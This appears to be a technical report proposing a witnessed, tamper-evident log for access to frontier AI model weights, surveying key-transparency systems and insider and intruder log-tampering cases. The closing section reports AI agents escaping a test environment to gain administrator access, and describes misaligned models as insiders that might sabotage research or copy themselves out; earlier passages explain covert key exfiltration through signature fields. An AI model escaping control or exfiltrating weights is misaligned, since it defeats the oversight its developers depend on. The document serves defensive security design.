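*Transparency Log Cosignatures* recommends ML-DSA-44, one of NIST's post-quantum signature schemes, for new witnesses. IPng's testing and staging witnesses already publish ML-DSA keys alongside their Ed25519 keys. An ML-DSA-44 signature is 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for Ed25519, so five of them add about 12 kilobytes to a checkpoint. That would burden websites, which send a certificate with each new connection, but it is negligible for a developer loading a one-terabyte model. Sigsum's early design allowed only Ed25519 and SHA-256, which kept the software simple but makes either algorithm harder to replace.

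Witnesses can protect the whole history of an existing log by signing only its latest checkpoint with ML-DSA while the old signatures are still secure, because that checkpoint's top hash depends on all the entries. The developer should first add the old co-signed checkpoints to the log as entries. Otherwise the new signature would protect the records but not the evidence of when they entered the log. The developer and readers also need to keep the witnesses' old public keys, since some witnesses, such as IPng, replace their keys every year.

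New signatures would not help if SHA-256 itself failed, because an attacker might then find two different entries with the same hash. Before that happened, the developer would have to rebuild the tree with a stronger hash function, and readers with the full entries would have to confirm that both trees contained the same records.

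## Logs that keep their entries private: key transparency

Witnesses can co-sign a log without reading it, although the entries in certificate logs are public anyway. A messaging service such as WhatsApp needs more privacy. It hands out its users' encryption keys, and users need evidence that everyone gets the same key for the same person, but the company can't publish its customers' phone numbers to prove this. Since 2015 researchers have developed private logs for this purpose under the name key transparency, and WhatsApp, iMessage and Signal now use them.

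### How a messaging service could read encrypted messages

In end-to-end encrypted messaging, Bob's phone encrypts a message with Alice's public key, and only Alice's phone has the private key that decrypts it. Bob's phone gets Alice's public key from the messaging service. If the service sends a key of its own instead, it can read Bob's message, encrypt it again with Alice's real key and pass it on. An intruder who controlled the service's key directory could do the same, and so could a government that forced the service to cooperate.

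Alice and Bob can detect this by comparing a 60-digit number that WhatsApp computes from both their keys. They have to do so outside WhatsApp and repeat it whenever one of them changes phones. WhatsApp's owner, Meta (2023), calculated that a group of 100 people would need 4,950 comparisons.

A public log like those for certificates would let Alice's phone look for keys she never created. But it would also reveal who uses the service, and someone would have to read every entry on Alice's behalf. A bank can pay a monitor to do that, but most chat app users would not pay for one.

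### CONIKS

*CONIKS* (Melara, Blankstein and colleagues, 2015) avoids both problems by arranging the Merkle tree by user instead of by time. Each user has an index, a string of bits that gives the route from the top of the tree to that user's entry, with 0 for left and 1 for right. Alice's entry can be in only one place, so her phone can check that place and ignore the rest of the tree. If she has no entry, the service can prove it by showing that the place is empty or that someone else's entry occupies that branch.

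The system works as follows:

1. The service computes Alice's index from her username with a verifiable random function. Only the holder of a secret key can compute this function, but the service can prove to anyone who knows the name that the result is correct. CONIKS used a slightly simpler relative, a verifiable unpredictable function, and hashed its output.
2. At that index, the service stores a commitment in place of Alice's key. A simple commitment is hash(name, key, r), where r is a long random number, or salt. Nobody can learn or test the contents without r. The service can later "open" the commitment by revealing the contents and r, but it can't open it to a different key.
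3. At regular intervals, called epochs, the service signs a snapshot containing the top hash, the epoch number and the hash of the previous snapshot.
4. When Bob looks up Alice, the service sends him her key, r, the proof of her index and an inclusion proof, which his phone checks against the signed snapshot.
5. Alice's phone looks up her own entry every epoch and warns her if it finds a key that she did not create.
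6. Auditors, who may be other messaging providers or anyone else, check that each snapshot follows the last one they saw. Users' phones compare their own snapshots with those of auditors picked at random.

Suppose the service replaces Alice's key with a false one. If the false key is in the tree that everyone sees, her phone finds it at the next check. If the service shows the false key only to Bob, it creates a split view, which people can expose by comparing snapshots, as they can with checkpoints in a certificate log.

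Melara and colleagues calculated that, for a service with four billion users and hourly epochs, a phone would download 17.6 kilobytes a day to check its user's entry. A lookup would take 1,216 bytes, made up of 33 hashes, a 96-byte proof of the index and a 64-byte signature.

Alice's warning does not always prove wrongdoing. By default, the service can change her key without a signature from her old one, so that she can recover her account after losing her phone. If the service fakes a request to change her key, only Alice knows she never made it. A stricter setting requires the old key to sign every change, but a user who loses that key loses the username too.

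### Why a plain hash is not enough

A simpler design would use the hash of each user's phone number as the index, but this would not keep the numbers private. Although nobody can run a hash function backwards, there are few enough phone numbers that someone could hash them all and look for matches.

Suppose an attacker asks such a service about an unregistered number. To prove that the number is absent, the service may have to show the entry that occupies that branch, including its full index. The attacker can then hash all ten billion ten-digit numbers until one gives the same index, which takes at most ten seconds on a computer that tries a billion a second. The matching number belongs to a customer, and the attacker can repeat the process to find others. Even an ordinary inclusion proof shows whether neighbouring branches are empty, which helps the attacker test likely names.

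With a verifiable random function, the attacker sees the same kind of index but can't compute the index of a guessed number without the secret key. The attacker has to query the service to test each guess, and the service can limit those queries. At 1,000 queries a day, testing ten billion numbers would take about 27,000 years.

The function must also have exactly one valid result for each name. Otherwise the service could put Alice's real key at one index and a false key at another, then send Alice to the first and Bob to the second. Both entries would be in the same tree, so comparing snapshots would not expose the false key.

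The salt in the commitment prevents a similar guessing attack on the contents. Without it, someone who had Alice's index and one of her old keys could hash that key and check whether the directory still contained it.

*Speranza* (2023), a paper on signing software, points out that whoever verifies a verifiable random function's result has to know the name that went in. This doesn't matter for lookups, because Bob already knows Alice's name. But an auditor who must not learn any names can't check that the service has put each entry in the right place.

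### What a private log still reveals

The size of the tree shows the maximum number of users. A service can hide the true number by adding dummy entries, which outsiders can't tell from real ones. *Another Take At Public Key Distribution* (Bonneau, 2015), a message from one of the designers of CONIKS, quotes Andres Erbsen's criticism that CONIKS "doesn't usefully hide any userspace statistics" without dummies. Erbsen pointed out that a simpler design could use dummy entries just as well.

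CONIKS can also reveal when a user's key changes. A user's index never changes, so anyone who has looked up Alice once knows where her entry is from then on. If Bob's entry is next to hers and his key has not changed, a change in the hashes along his route can show that she has a new key, and so perhaps a new phone. The service could prevent this by moving everyone to a new index, but it would have to rebuild the whole tree each time. The service also sees who looks up whom, unless users send their requests through other providers.

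### Keeping every old key

CONIKS requires each user's phone to check the user's key in every epoch. Its auditors check that the snapshots form a single chain, but not what changed inside the tree, so a service could insert a false key for one epoch and remove it in the next. Alice's phone would detect this only if it checked that epoch. With hourly epochs, that means 8,760 checks a year, and a phone that has been off for a week has to go back through every epoch it missed.

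*SEEMless* (Chase, Deshpande and colleagues, 2019) changed the tree so that the service never overwrites a key. *OPTIKS* (Len, Chase and colleagues, 2024) explains that when Alice gets a new key, the service adds it as a new version at a new index, and auditors check that each epoch only adds entries. A false key therefore stays in the tree permanently, and Alice's phone can see every key the service has ever listed for her in the latest tree. The new index also makes it harder for her contacts to follow her key changes. *SEEMless* reported that new keys could take effect in less than a minute, compared with the hour proposed for earlier designs.

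Keeping every version means that Bob's phone must also check which one is current. SEEMless uses a second tree that contains only outdated versions. If Alice's current key is version 3, the service proves that version 3 is in the main tree and not in the outdated one. This roughly doubles the storage, and both trees keep growing. Parakeet, a 2023 design that WhatsApp draws on, reduces the growth by marking old entries for deletion, but this complicates the bookkeeping.

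Len and colleagues dropped the second tree in their system, OPTIKS. The service shows Bob's phone versions 1 to 3 of Alice's key and proves that there is no version 4. This is simpler, but Bob learns how often Alice has changed her key. To limit both storage and this leak, OPTIKS starts a new tree every month or so with only the latest keys, and the service can delete the old trees. A user who stayed offline until the service had deleted a month's tree could never find out whether that tree had listed a false key.

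### The systems in use

Google built a directory that closely followed CONIKS but abandoned it, according to *Speranza*. Several large services have since launched their own.

| Service | Launched | Who checks for split views |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp | 2023 | Cloudflare, since 2024 |
| iMessage | 2023 | Users' own devices |
| Messenger | 2025 | Cloudflare |
| Signal | August 2026 | Users' apps, which require signatures from Signal, Cloudflare and Trail of Bits |

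WhatsApp started without an outside auditor. WhatsApp (2023) described adding new keys every five minutes and publishing proofs that the directory only grows, which it kept in storage that prevents deletion for five years. To guard against split views, WhatsApp signed each top hash, and the app verified the signature. That would stop an intruder who had taken over other parts of WhatsApp's systems but not the signing key, but WhatsApp itself could have signed two histories. The app also checked a user's own key only when the user opened a page to verify a contact, and it did not yet check past versions. A false key that lasted a few hours could therefore have gone unnoticed, even though it remained in the tree.

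Cloudflare began auditing the directory in 2024. According to Meunier and Galicer's *Cloudflare helps verify the security of end-to-end encrypted messages*, WhatsApp sends Cloudflare each new epoch's number with the old and new top hashes. Cloudflare checks that it has not signed a different hash for that epoch, adds the time and signs. A slower program then downloads the changes and verifies that WhatsApp only added to the tree. Cloudflare sees no phone numbers or keys at either stage. People can check its signatures on a website or with a command-line tool, and Cloudflare's *Key Transparency Auditor* documents an interface for monitoring its work. A signature protects a particular user from a split view only if someone compares the signed hash with the top hash that the user's phone received.

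Outages have disrupted the audit. *Auditing Key Transparency*, a talk by Galicer, Meunier and Lewi, described incidents in which WhatsApp's log stopped publishing new epochs. Changes piled up until the proofs were six times their usual size, more than Cloudflare had planned for. The speakers said that so few organizations audit these directories because the expertise is rare, the designs differ, and the volume is expensive to process. Meta's *Key transparency comes to Messenger* (2025) reports hundreds of thousands of new keys about every two minutes.

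Apple relies more on its users' devices. According to Apple's *Advancing iMessage security*, the devices verify the consistency proofs themselves and make sure that all devices on an account see the same directory. Apple writes that this can detect split views even if an attacker controls both the key directory and the service that vouches for it.

Signal has the strictest published rule on outside signatures. *Introducing Automatic Key Verification* (Yen, 2026) announced the feature on 11 August, after [limited testing earlier in the year](S21).

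Trail of Bits (2026), a security company that wrote its own auditing software, explains that Signal's app accepts a top hash only if all three auditors have endorsed its history within the last seven days. A dishonest server could show one user a false history that branches off from the last endorsed version, but after a week that user's app would display a warning. The seven-day window lets an auditor be offline for days without triggering warnings. The check is unavailable in some cases, such as after a contact changes phone numbers, and Signal's *What is Automatic Key Verification?* advises users to compare safety numbers by hand instead.

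The IETF formed a working group in 2023 to develop a common standard. The group's draft *Key Transparency Architecture* (2024) describes an approach that generally makes a false key as visible to the key's owner as to the owner's contacts.

### What carries over to a weight-access log

Cloudflare's audits show that an outside company can verify the history of a very large log without reading it. A weight-access log would be easier to verify because it can keep its entries in order of arrival. In a tree arranged by user, new entries are scattered, so an auditor has to process many branches. Len and colleagues' formulas give about 160 hashes for adding ten entries to a directory of 40,000 in OPTIKS, and twice as many in SEEMless. A witness needs only ten hashes for a log of the same size kept in order of arrival.

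The developer should still salt every entry by adding a random number to it. The hashes in a proof hide the other entries only if nobody can guess what those entries contain, and records of access are easy to guess. Suppose each entry names one of 3,000 accounts, one of 20 models, one of 500 servers and a time to the second. That makes about 2.6 trillion possible entries for a given day, and a computer testing a billion a second could try them all in 43 minutes. A witness could check these guesses against a consistency proof, which sometimes includes the hash of a single entry. The salt prevents this, and also lets the developer open one entry for an insurer or a court without revealing the rest.

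Salted entries also let a log operator delete personal data. When someone leaves WhatsApp, the service erases the contents of that person's entries but keeps their hashes, so the tree stays intact. The app also checks that WhatsApp has deleted everything older than any deleted entry. A developer could adopt the same rule for old access records, so that it could not single out an embarrassing entry to erase. Readers would need to keep their own copies for as long as investigators might need them.

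Salt does not hide how fast the log grows. If a log that usually gains 40 entries a night suddenly gains 4,000, a witness might guess that the developer is about to release a model. The developer could add dummy entries to bring every ten-minute batch up to the same size. Readers would then have to open the dummies to confirm that they are empty, and the key service must never accept a dummy as the record of a real access.

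The developer could keep a second tree, arranged by account, to answer questions that can't be answered briefly from a log in order of arrival. If a regulator asked how often a contractor's account had loaded a model, the developer could show accesses 1 to 12 and prove that the tree has no number 13, as OPTIKS does with keys. The regulator would not have to read anyone else's records. The answer would cover only the accesses recorded in the tree, and someone would have to check that the two trees agreed.

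### Nobody holds the matching key

Alice knows which keys are hers, just as a domain owner knows which certificates to expect. Model weights have no such owner outside the company. Copying them leaves the original unchanged, and the model's customers don't notice. The developer is the party that would normally object to a theft, but it also keeps the log.

Engineers could fill part of this gap by running software on their computers that checks the entries under their own accounts and reports any access they did not make. This would expose an intruder with a stolen password, or an administrator who used a colleague's account. But an engineer's denial alone would prove little, just as Alice can't prove that she never asked for a new key. If every request needed a signature from a key on the engineer's own device, as under the stricter setting in CONIKS, a missing signature would be evidence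 that the engineer did not make the request.

Len and colleagues noticed that people who leave a messaging service stop checking their keys, so OPTIKS keeps a permanent record of closed accounts to prevent the service from impersonating their owners later. A developer could likewise record the date each employee's access ended, and software could flag any later entry under that employee's account.

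None of this helps if an engineer steals the weights through their own account, or if the company's managers order a copy they want to hide from a regulator. The engineer who made the copy would recognize the entry as genuine, and the regulator has no key of its own to compare with the entry.

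## A witnessed log of weight access, worked through

A developer could combine a key service, salted entries and outside witnesses in a single weight-access log. This is a proposal. Neither RAND's security guidance nor the draft standard based on it describes a frontier developer running such a log, and the recent prototypes are research projects that record other things, such as AI agents' actions. A company could be keeping one without having announced it.

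The closest published idea is in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), which deals with thieves who smuggle weights out inside a model's ordinary output. It suggests one Merkle tree for records of the model's outputs and another for saved versions of the model. Systems that refer to an entry would keep its hash and check from time to time that the entry is still there. If the developer controlled all those systems, it could still rewrite the trees and the saved hashes together.

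### What current guidance asks for

RAND defined five security levels for model weights in 2024, and its advice on access records becomes stricter up to the fourth.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Records of weight access |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Which account accessed the weights, and when |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | All sensitive interactions, in storage that allows writing but not editing |
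| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Every authorized full copy, with manual checks and automated searches for anomalies |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state-backed groups | Logs that the hardware makes uneditable, with an alert for anything unfamiliar |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | No further logging rule, but complete network isolation |

For SL4, RAND suggests sending log entries to a separate network through a data diode, a device that lets data flow in only one direction. An intruder on the main network could then add entries but not change existing ones, though an administrator of the separate network could still change them. RAND was concerned with theft, not with developers that edit their own records, and it does not ask anyone outside the company to hold a copy of the log or sign anything.

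The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with AI developers' security staff, is turning the top level into a standard. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) lists controls in ten families, none of which is for audit logging. This omission matters less because the first draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, and it supplements NIST's general security catalogue, whose audit rules would still apply.

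The draft contains two logging rules. Developers must use "tamper-evident logging" when they verify attestations from the chips that run protected models, and they must log the activities of anyone who needs an escort in a secure area. Neither rule covers who loaded or copied a model. The draft also doesn't specify who should be able to detect tampering. Its rules for secure facilities allow a developer's own security chief to approve the site, and Thiergart and colleagues list the value of this self-certification as an open question.

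### From a request to a released key

Suppose a job asks for the key to a model early on a Sunday. The key service creates a record with these fields, which becomes entry 52,614 in the log:

| Field | Example | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence number | 8,112 | Key service |
| Time | Sunday, 02:14:07 UTC | Key service's clock |
| Action | Release key | Job's request |
| Model | Hash of the weight file | Key service |
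| Requester | Job's public key and the account behind it | Job's signature |
| Destination | Server's identity and software version | Server's attestation |
| Approval | Entry 52,377, with two people's signatures | Earlier log entry |
| Purpose | Safety evaluation | Requester, unchecked |

The two signatures follow the SL5 draft, which wants two people to authorize operations on protected weights.

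The key service has to write the record in a fixed format, since the same facts written in two ways give two different hashes. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, use a binary format with strict rules for the order of fields and the encoding of numbers. The key service then picks a random 32-byte salt and computes

commitment = SHA-256(salt, record).

Only the commitment goes into the tree, so the log operator never needs to see the record. The key service signs the commitment, stores the record and salt in encrypted form, and sends copies to the readers.

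At 02:15:00 the operator signs a checkpoint that covers the new entry and sends it to seven witnesses. Five must co-sign, so the system still works with two witnesses offline and withstands two dishonest ones. The operator returns the co-signed checkpoint and an inclusion proof to the key service, which verifies that the proof is for its own commitment and then releases the key, probably within a few seconds.

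With one checkpoint a minute, a job waits about half a minute on average. Most users could probably accept that wait, since a server that reads 10 gigabytes a second already needs 100 seconds to load a one-terabyte model. The operator could shorten the wait by issuing an extra checkpoint whenever a request arrives.

### What the prototypes cost

Recording an access takes little computing power. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured a typical delay of 48 microseconds per event in their recorder for AI agents, which used 512 bytes of storage for each event. Beshane needed 97 milliseconds to build and sign a tree of 100,000 records and about 4 microseconds to verify an inclusion proof.

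Bursts of requests are harder to handle. After an outage, a developer might have to load a model on 10,000 servers at once. Beshane's prototype would take about 41 seconds to process 10,000 requests when it waits for the disk. Using more processor threads didn't help, because the prototype wrote the records one at a time to keep them in order.

*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) tested a system that signs, timestamps and logs records of AI agents' work. With 314 machines in ten regions sending records, the system lost none but accepted at most 61.6 requests a second. One request in a hundred took 26.8 seconds or longer. At 61.6 requests a second, the same 10,000 requests would take 162 seconds. A key service could avoid most of this delay by writing many requests to disk together, since they all wait for the next checkpoint anyway.

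A similar record could cover training, which bypasses the key service. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a signed, append-only chain of training steps that lets outsiders check what data went into a model. In a test on a two-billion-parameter model, training took up to 19% longer and used up to 11% more memory. The paper's "witness" is a certificate that the trainer produces, not an outside party. It records how the weights changed but not who read them.

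### Six attacks

In this example, an administrator controls the log server, its signing key and the stored records, but not the key service or the readers' systems. At most two of the seven witnesses are dishonest.

| Attack | Who catches it | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Editing an old entry | Witnesses | At the next checkpoint, within a minute |
| Deleting an old entry | Witnesses | At the next checkpoint, within a minute |
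| Backdating a new entry | A reader's software | When it receives the entry |
| Rewriting a key request before the next checkpoint | Key service | Before it releases the key |
| Showing an investigator a second log | The investigator | On checking the co-signatures and the log's key |
| Losing the record behind a commitment | A reader | On asking for the record, or sooner if copies are due |

The administrator might edit an old entry by changing the destination in entry 52,614 and rebuilding the tree. The operator then can't produce a valid consistency proof for the next checkpoint, so the honest witnesses refuse to sign and the key service stops releasing keys. The developer could describe the stoppage as a software fault, so witnesses should report failed proofs directly to the readers. If the administrator changes only the stored record without rebuilding the tree, the witnesses won't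 detect the change, but a reader can by hashing the record with its salt and comparing the result with the commitment.

**Deleting an old entry.** Removing an entry from the tree shifts every later entry, so the next consistency proof fails. When Bindschaedler and colleagues edited or deleted events at ten positions in a simple hash chain, their checks missed only the change at the last position, because no later event contained its hash. A co-signed checkpoint fixes both the log's size and its top hash, so it protects every entry it covers, including the last.

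Suppose the administrator steals a model on Sunday and on Thursday adds an approval backdated to the previous Friday. The witnesses sign the new checkpoint, because adding an entry is allowed. But the approval is missing from Thursday's 14:30 checkpoint and present in the 14:31 one, and both carry dated co-signatures. A reader's software can therefore flag any entry dated more than, say, two minutes before the first checkpoint that includes it. Browsers had no comparable check on the start dates that WoSign wrote in its certificates.

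The readers have to keep the old checkpoints for this. One checkpoint a minute adds up to 525,600 a year, which take up about 6.5 gigabytes even with five large post-quantum signatures on each.

**Rewriting before the next checkpoint.** Between 02:14:07 and 02:15:00, no witness has seen entry 52,614. The administrator could replace it, and the witnesses would sign the result. But the inclusion proof would not match the key service's commitment, so the service would withhold the key and the administrator would have hidden only a failed request. If the key service instead released keys on the operator's promise to log them, as browsers accept certificates based on SCTs, the administrator would have up to a minute to hide a successful theft.

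Other entries, such as refused requests and hourly storage counts, lack this protection because no one is waiting for a proof of them. The systems that produce these entries should number and sign each one, so that an altered entry has no valid signature. The administrator could also delay the checkpoints to gain time, so readers need an alarm that goes off if, for example, two minutes pass without a new checkpoint.

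An attacker who takes over the key service can write false entries from the start. Seyedkazemi Ardebili acknowledges the same limit in NovaFabric, where someone with the signing key can sign a false record that no later check will detect.

The administrator could show an investigator a second, conflicting version of the log. To be convincing, that version would need co-signatures from five witnesses, and the administrator can get only two. The investigator can reject it without contacting anyone, provided the list of witnesses' keys did not come from the administrator.

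A decoy log is harder to spot. Witnesses treat each log separately, so the developer could run a second log under another name, fill it with harmless entries from the start, and have all seven witnesses honestly co-sign it. Every proof and signature would be valid. To catch this, the investigator must know which log the key service uses. The developer should therefore publish the log's name and key before the first entry and include both in the software that attestation covers.

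**Losing the record behind a commitment.** The administrator deletes the record and salt for entry 52,614. The tree does not change, and every proof still passes. The commitment shows that something entered the log between 02:14 and 02:15 on Sunday, but without the salt nobody can test a guess about what it was. Bindschaedler and colleagues report the same weakness in their recorder, and it applies to any log that stores only hashes.

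The remedy is to move the records out of the administrator's control quickly. The key service could refuse new requests if a reader's server had not confirmed receipt of the last hour's records. The service should encrypt the records with a key that the readers hold, because a developer who held the key could lose it instead of losing the records. But readers could then open every record. Bindschaedler and colleagues give each event its own key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives only three keys, but this depends on the operator agreeing to hand them over.

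### Getting checkpoints across an air gap

The SL5 draft requires an air gap, meaning that the network holding protected models can have no external connections. The log, however, has to send checkpoints out and receive co-signatures back.

The log sends out very little data. A checkpoint of about 200 bytes each minute adds up to 288 kilobytes a day, and sending out a one-terabyte model at that rate would take about 9,500 years. The witnesses also need consistency proofs, which are at most 672 bytes each for a log of a million entries. If the operator also uses post-quantum signatures, the total rises to about 4.6 megabytes a day, and the terabyte would take almost 600 years. RAND advises developers to assume that a thief could need only a tenth of the data or less, because compressed or partial weights may still be useful. Sending out a tenth at the higher rate would take almost 60 years.

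RAND's limit for an isolated network is 50 gigabytes a month, and the log's checkpoints would use less than 1% of that. However, RAND also expects transfers to be rare and several people to approve each one, which rules out 1,440 transfers a day. A developer would need a standing exception for checkpoints.

Keeping messages small also does not protect small secrets. The key that decrypts a model may be only 32 bytes long, and someone who controlled the log server could hide it in fields that normally look random, such as the signature. An accomplice who already had the encrypted file could then decrypt the model. The log server must therefore have no access to decryption keys. A separate machine at the boundary should also recompute each top hash from the commitments and block any message that does not have the expected format.

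Five post-quantum co-signatures a minute add up to about 17 megabytes of incoming data a day. The SL5 draft requires developers to hold and screen all incoming data, mainly because it might contain material designed to corrupt a model. Co-signatures are easy to screen because a simple device can verify each one with the witness's public key and discard everything else.

A developer could handle the traffic in three ways:

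- **Two one-way links.** One data diode carries checkpoints out and another brings co-signatures in. The key service can wait for the witnesses as before, but the two diodes together form a two-way connection, which the SL5 draft forbids.
- **A daily courier.** Someone carries a checkpoint out once a day and brings the co-signatures back. The key service can't wait that long, so it has to release keys first, and an administrator has up to a day to rewrite the entries.
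- **Witnesses inside the gap.** Seven outside organizations each install a sealed signing device in the isolated network. The devices co-sign every minute, and a courier takes the latest checkpoint out each day.

Installing witnesses inside the air gap seems most practical under the current draft. The developer would have physical control of the devices, so their owners would need to inspect them regularly. But even if the developer extracted the keys from five of them, it could rewrite only the log entries made since the last checkpoint was sent out of the building.

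### Cheaper alternatives

The minimum is a hash chain that the developer keeps itself. *AuditWeave* (2026), a software library for recording AI-assisted work, uses one. Publishing the latest hash outside the company is still future work for the project, so the chain doesn't protect against tampering by whoever keeps it. Several established methods would improve on this with less effort than a network of witnesses requires.

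| Method | An old entry edited later | A second history prepared in advance | Must anything return across the air gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write-once storage | Prevented on the original drive | Not detected | No |
| Trusted timestamps | Detected | Not detected | Only to store them inside |
| Hash in a newspaper | Detected back to the last notice | Detected | No |
| Hash on a blockchain | Detected back to the last posting | Detected, if everyone checks the same address | No |
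| Witnesses | Blocked at the next checkpoint | Blocked | Yes, unless the witnesses are inside |

**Write-once storage** physically or electronically prevents changes to saved data. *AI Integrity* (2026) recommends it for AI developers' datasets, along with approval by several people and regular re-hashing. Write-once storage also preserves the records themselves, which witnesses can't do. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on such storage sufficient for internal audits. But an outside investigator has to trust that the drive they are given is the original and not a second one with a doctored log.

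**Trusted timestamps** come from a company that signs a hash together with the current time. If the developer gets one for every checkpoint, an administrator who later edits an old entry cannot get a backdated timestamp for the altered log. But the timestamping company does not check whether each checkpoint extends the previous one, so a developer could timestamp both an honest log and a doctored one from the first day and later show whichever it preferred.

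**A newspaper notice** prevents this because every buyer sees the same hash. It also works with an air gap, since an employee can copy the hash's 64 characters from a screen by hand. With a daily notice, an administrator has up to a day to change the log before the next hash is printed.

**A blockchain** offers the same publicity with less delay. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computation needed to post a hash and projected a fee of about $6.89 per posting on Ethereum itself and about a quarter of a cent on a cheaper network built on top of it. Posting every minute for a year would cost $3.6 million on Ethereum or about $1,200 on the cheaper network. They argue for a blockchain mainly because two parties in a dispute don't have to agree beforehand on whom to trust. They accept that a transparency log or a timestamping service may be simpler and cheaper when the parties can agree,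 as a developer and its regulator can.

A developer that wanted protection soon could start with write-once storage, a timestamp every minute and a hash published once a day. This would expose an administrator who tried to edit last month's records, and it doesn't depend on witness services, which are still mostly experimental. Witnesses are worth the extra trouble when the developer itself is under suspicion, because they block a doctored history before the key service acts on it and give the developer less than a day to prepare one.

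## Whose misconduct such a log could expose

Outside witnesses help far more against an administrator who tampers with the log than against an engineer who misuses permission to load a model. Court records and investigators' reports describe several people who altered or deleted logs. None of these cases involved a witnessed log or, as far as is known, the weights of a frontier model, so any claim about what a witness would have changed is a judgement.

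### Intruders with administrator rights

An intruder who had stolen weights would want to delete the entries for the key requests and any that showed how they got in. DigiNotar's intruder deleted or altered database records on the CA servers. Hoogstraaten and colleagues made about 400 disk images of 265 systems and still couldn't determine how many false certificates existed.

Some of the investigators' best clues were things the intruder had overlooked. Several CA servers held serial numbers that matched nothing in DigiNotar's official records, which pointed to certificates nobody had found yet. Routine entries about automatic revocation lists showed that certain signing keys had been active and therefore open to abuse. The intruder also once connected for a few seconds without a proxy, which may have revealed a real internet address.

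Keeping a copy of the log on a separate server would catch much of this tampering without any witnesses. Witnesses matter if the intruder also reaches that server, which a patient intruder may have time to do. The intruders who spread through updates to SolarWinds' software, probably working for Russian intelligence, had about 14 months of undetected access, according to *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). With witnesses, investigators could tell which entries had not changed since the last co-signed checkpoint. They still couldn't recover events that nobody recorded. DigiNotar, for example, could not produce records of when staff had used the smartcards that activated its signing keys.

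### Employees who copy weights

Sella Nevo, who directs the RAND centre that studied the security of model weights, doubts that any chief executive could name 50 employees who each deserve 98% confidence. Even with 50 such people, he told Rodriguez and Harris, giving them all full read access would be dangerous. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one of them leaks the weights is

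1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%.

The 98% is an illustration and not a measurement, but it shows how quickly small doubts add up.

When an employee with permission to load a model does so, the log records a genuine entry, so the easiest way to hide a theft is to make that entry look ordinary. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, took hundreds of confidential documents on AI chip technology, and a jury convicted him on all 14 counts in January 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*, 2026). Prosecutors alleged that he had pasted data from Google's files into a notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to his own account (The Hacker News, 2026).

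The indictment also described a false record. Fortune (2024) reported that a colleague had scanned Ding's badge at a Google building to make it look as if he was at work while he was in China. Google's staff discovered this when they reviewed surveillance footage after learning that Ding had presented himself to investors in Beijing as a company's chief executive. An append-only log of badge scans would have preserved the false entries, and witnesses would have co-signed them.

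Another case involves a frontier developer, though only one side's allegations are available so far. In its *Complaint* (2025), xAI accused a former engineer, Xuechen Li, of taking trade secrets. According to the complaint, Li deleted his browser history and system logs, and renamed and compressed files before uploading them to a personal system (PPC Land). NTD's *Elon Musk's xAI Sues Chinese Engineer, Who Joined Competitor OpenAI, for Theft* reports that xAI's security team noticed irregularities during a routine check. xAI also said that Li had admitted the theft in writing.

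Witnesses would probably have added little in either case. An engineer can clear the logs on a laptop but shouldn't be able to edit those on a central server. Routine checks, lists of approved jobs and counts of outgoing data are better defences against someone who is allowed to open the files.

### The log's administrators

Nickolas Sharp was a senior developer at a New York maker of wireless equipment, where his job included helping to keep the company secure. In December 2020 he used his administrator access to download gigabytes of its confidential data. He changed the company's log retention policies to hide the downloads and renamed session files to make colleagues appear responsible, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Employee Of Technology Company Sentenced To Six Years In Prison*. He then joined the team repairing the damage while posing as an anonymous hacker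 and demanding 50 bitcoin from the company.

Sharp had used a virtual private network to hide his real internet address, but his home connection failed briefly during the theft and exposed it, the U.S. Department of Justice found. He pleaded guilty in 2023.

Shortening a retention period can destroy evidence without drawing attention, because the system then deletes old records on schedule and the loss looks routine. This would not have worked with the witnessed log described earlier, because the readers would have had their own copies of the records. They would also have noticed if he had changed the name on a session later, but not if he had used a colleague's name from the start.

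A second copy of the log, kept by a different team, can catch an administrator without outside help. But relying on this alone is risky because the culprit may be on the repair team, as Sharp was. A culprit who helps run the investigation can influence which copy the others compare and how they explain a mismatch. Sharp would have had no such influence over checkpoints held by outside organizations.

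Cruder destruction is easier to notice, even without a witness. In February 2025 a Washington company that hosted data for federal agencies fired twin brothers, Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter, during an online meeting. Over the next several hours the brothers deleted about 96 government databases, according to evidence at Sohaib's trial described in FDIC OIG's *Federal Jury Convicts Virginia Man*. The jury convicted Sohaib of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, among other charges. Prosecutors also allege in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Virginia Men Arrested for Conspiring to Destroy Government Databases* that Muneeb asked an AI tool how to clear system logs about a minute after deleting one database. After destruction on this scale, co-signed checkpoints would help investigators confirm that a surviving copy of the log was genuine, but they would still need that copy.

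### Cloud providers

A developer that rents its computers also depends on the provider's staff, and witnesses can't help if one of them copies weights from a running server after an ordinary load. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators to protect weights even after someone has compromised the host machine, but find that current chips fall short. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on protected software on the server's main processor to isolate their memory, and chip makers' threat models leave out physical attacks. Nevo adds that customers who share a cloud server can sometimes infer each other's secrets from how the machine's resources are used, which witnesses can't help with either.

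Witnessed logs could help settle a dispute over who was responsible for a stolen model. The developer might blame the provider's staff, and the provider might reply that someone had used the developer's own credentials. Without them, each company would rely on records it had kept itself. A guilty provider would want to remove an administrator's session from its records, or change the storage counts that the developer uses to look for unlogged reads. If both companies had witnessed logs, neither could revise its records once the dispute began.

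### AI agents inside the company

Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI's models left a test environment in July 2026 and gained administrator-level access to part of the company's cloud systems. Thiergart and colleagues treat misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, as a distinct kind of insider that might sabotage research or copy itself to outside systems. Their first draft has no measures specifically for this threat, though they expect defences against hostile states to cover much of it.

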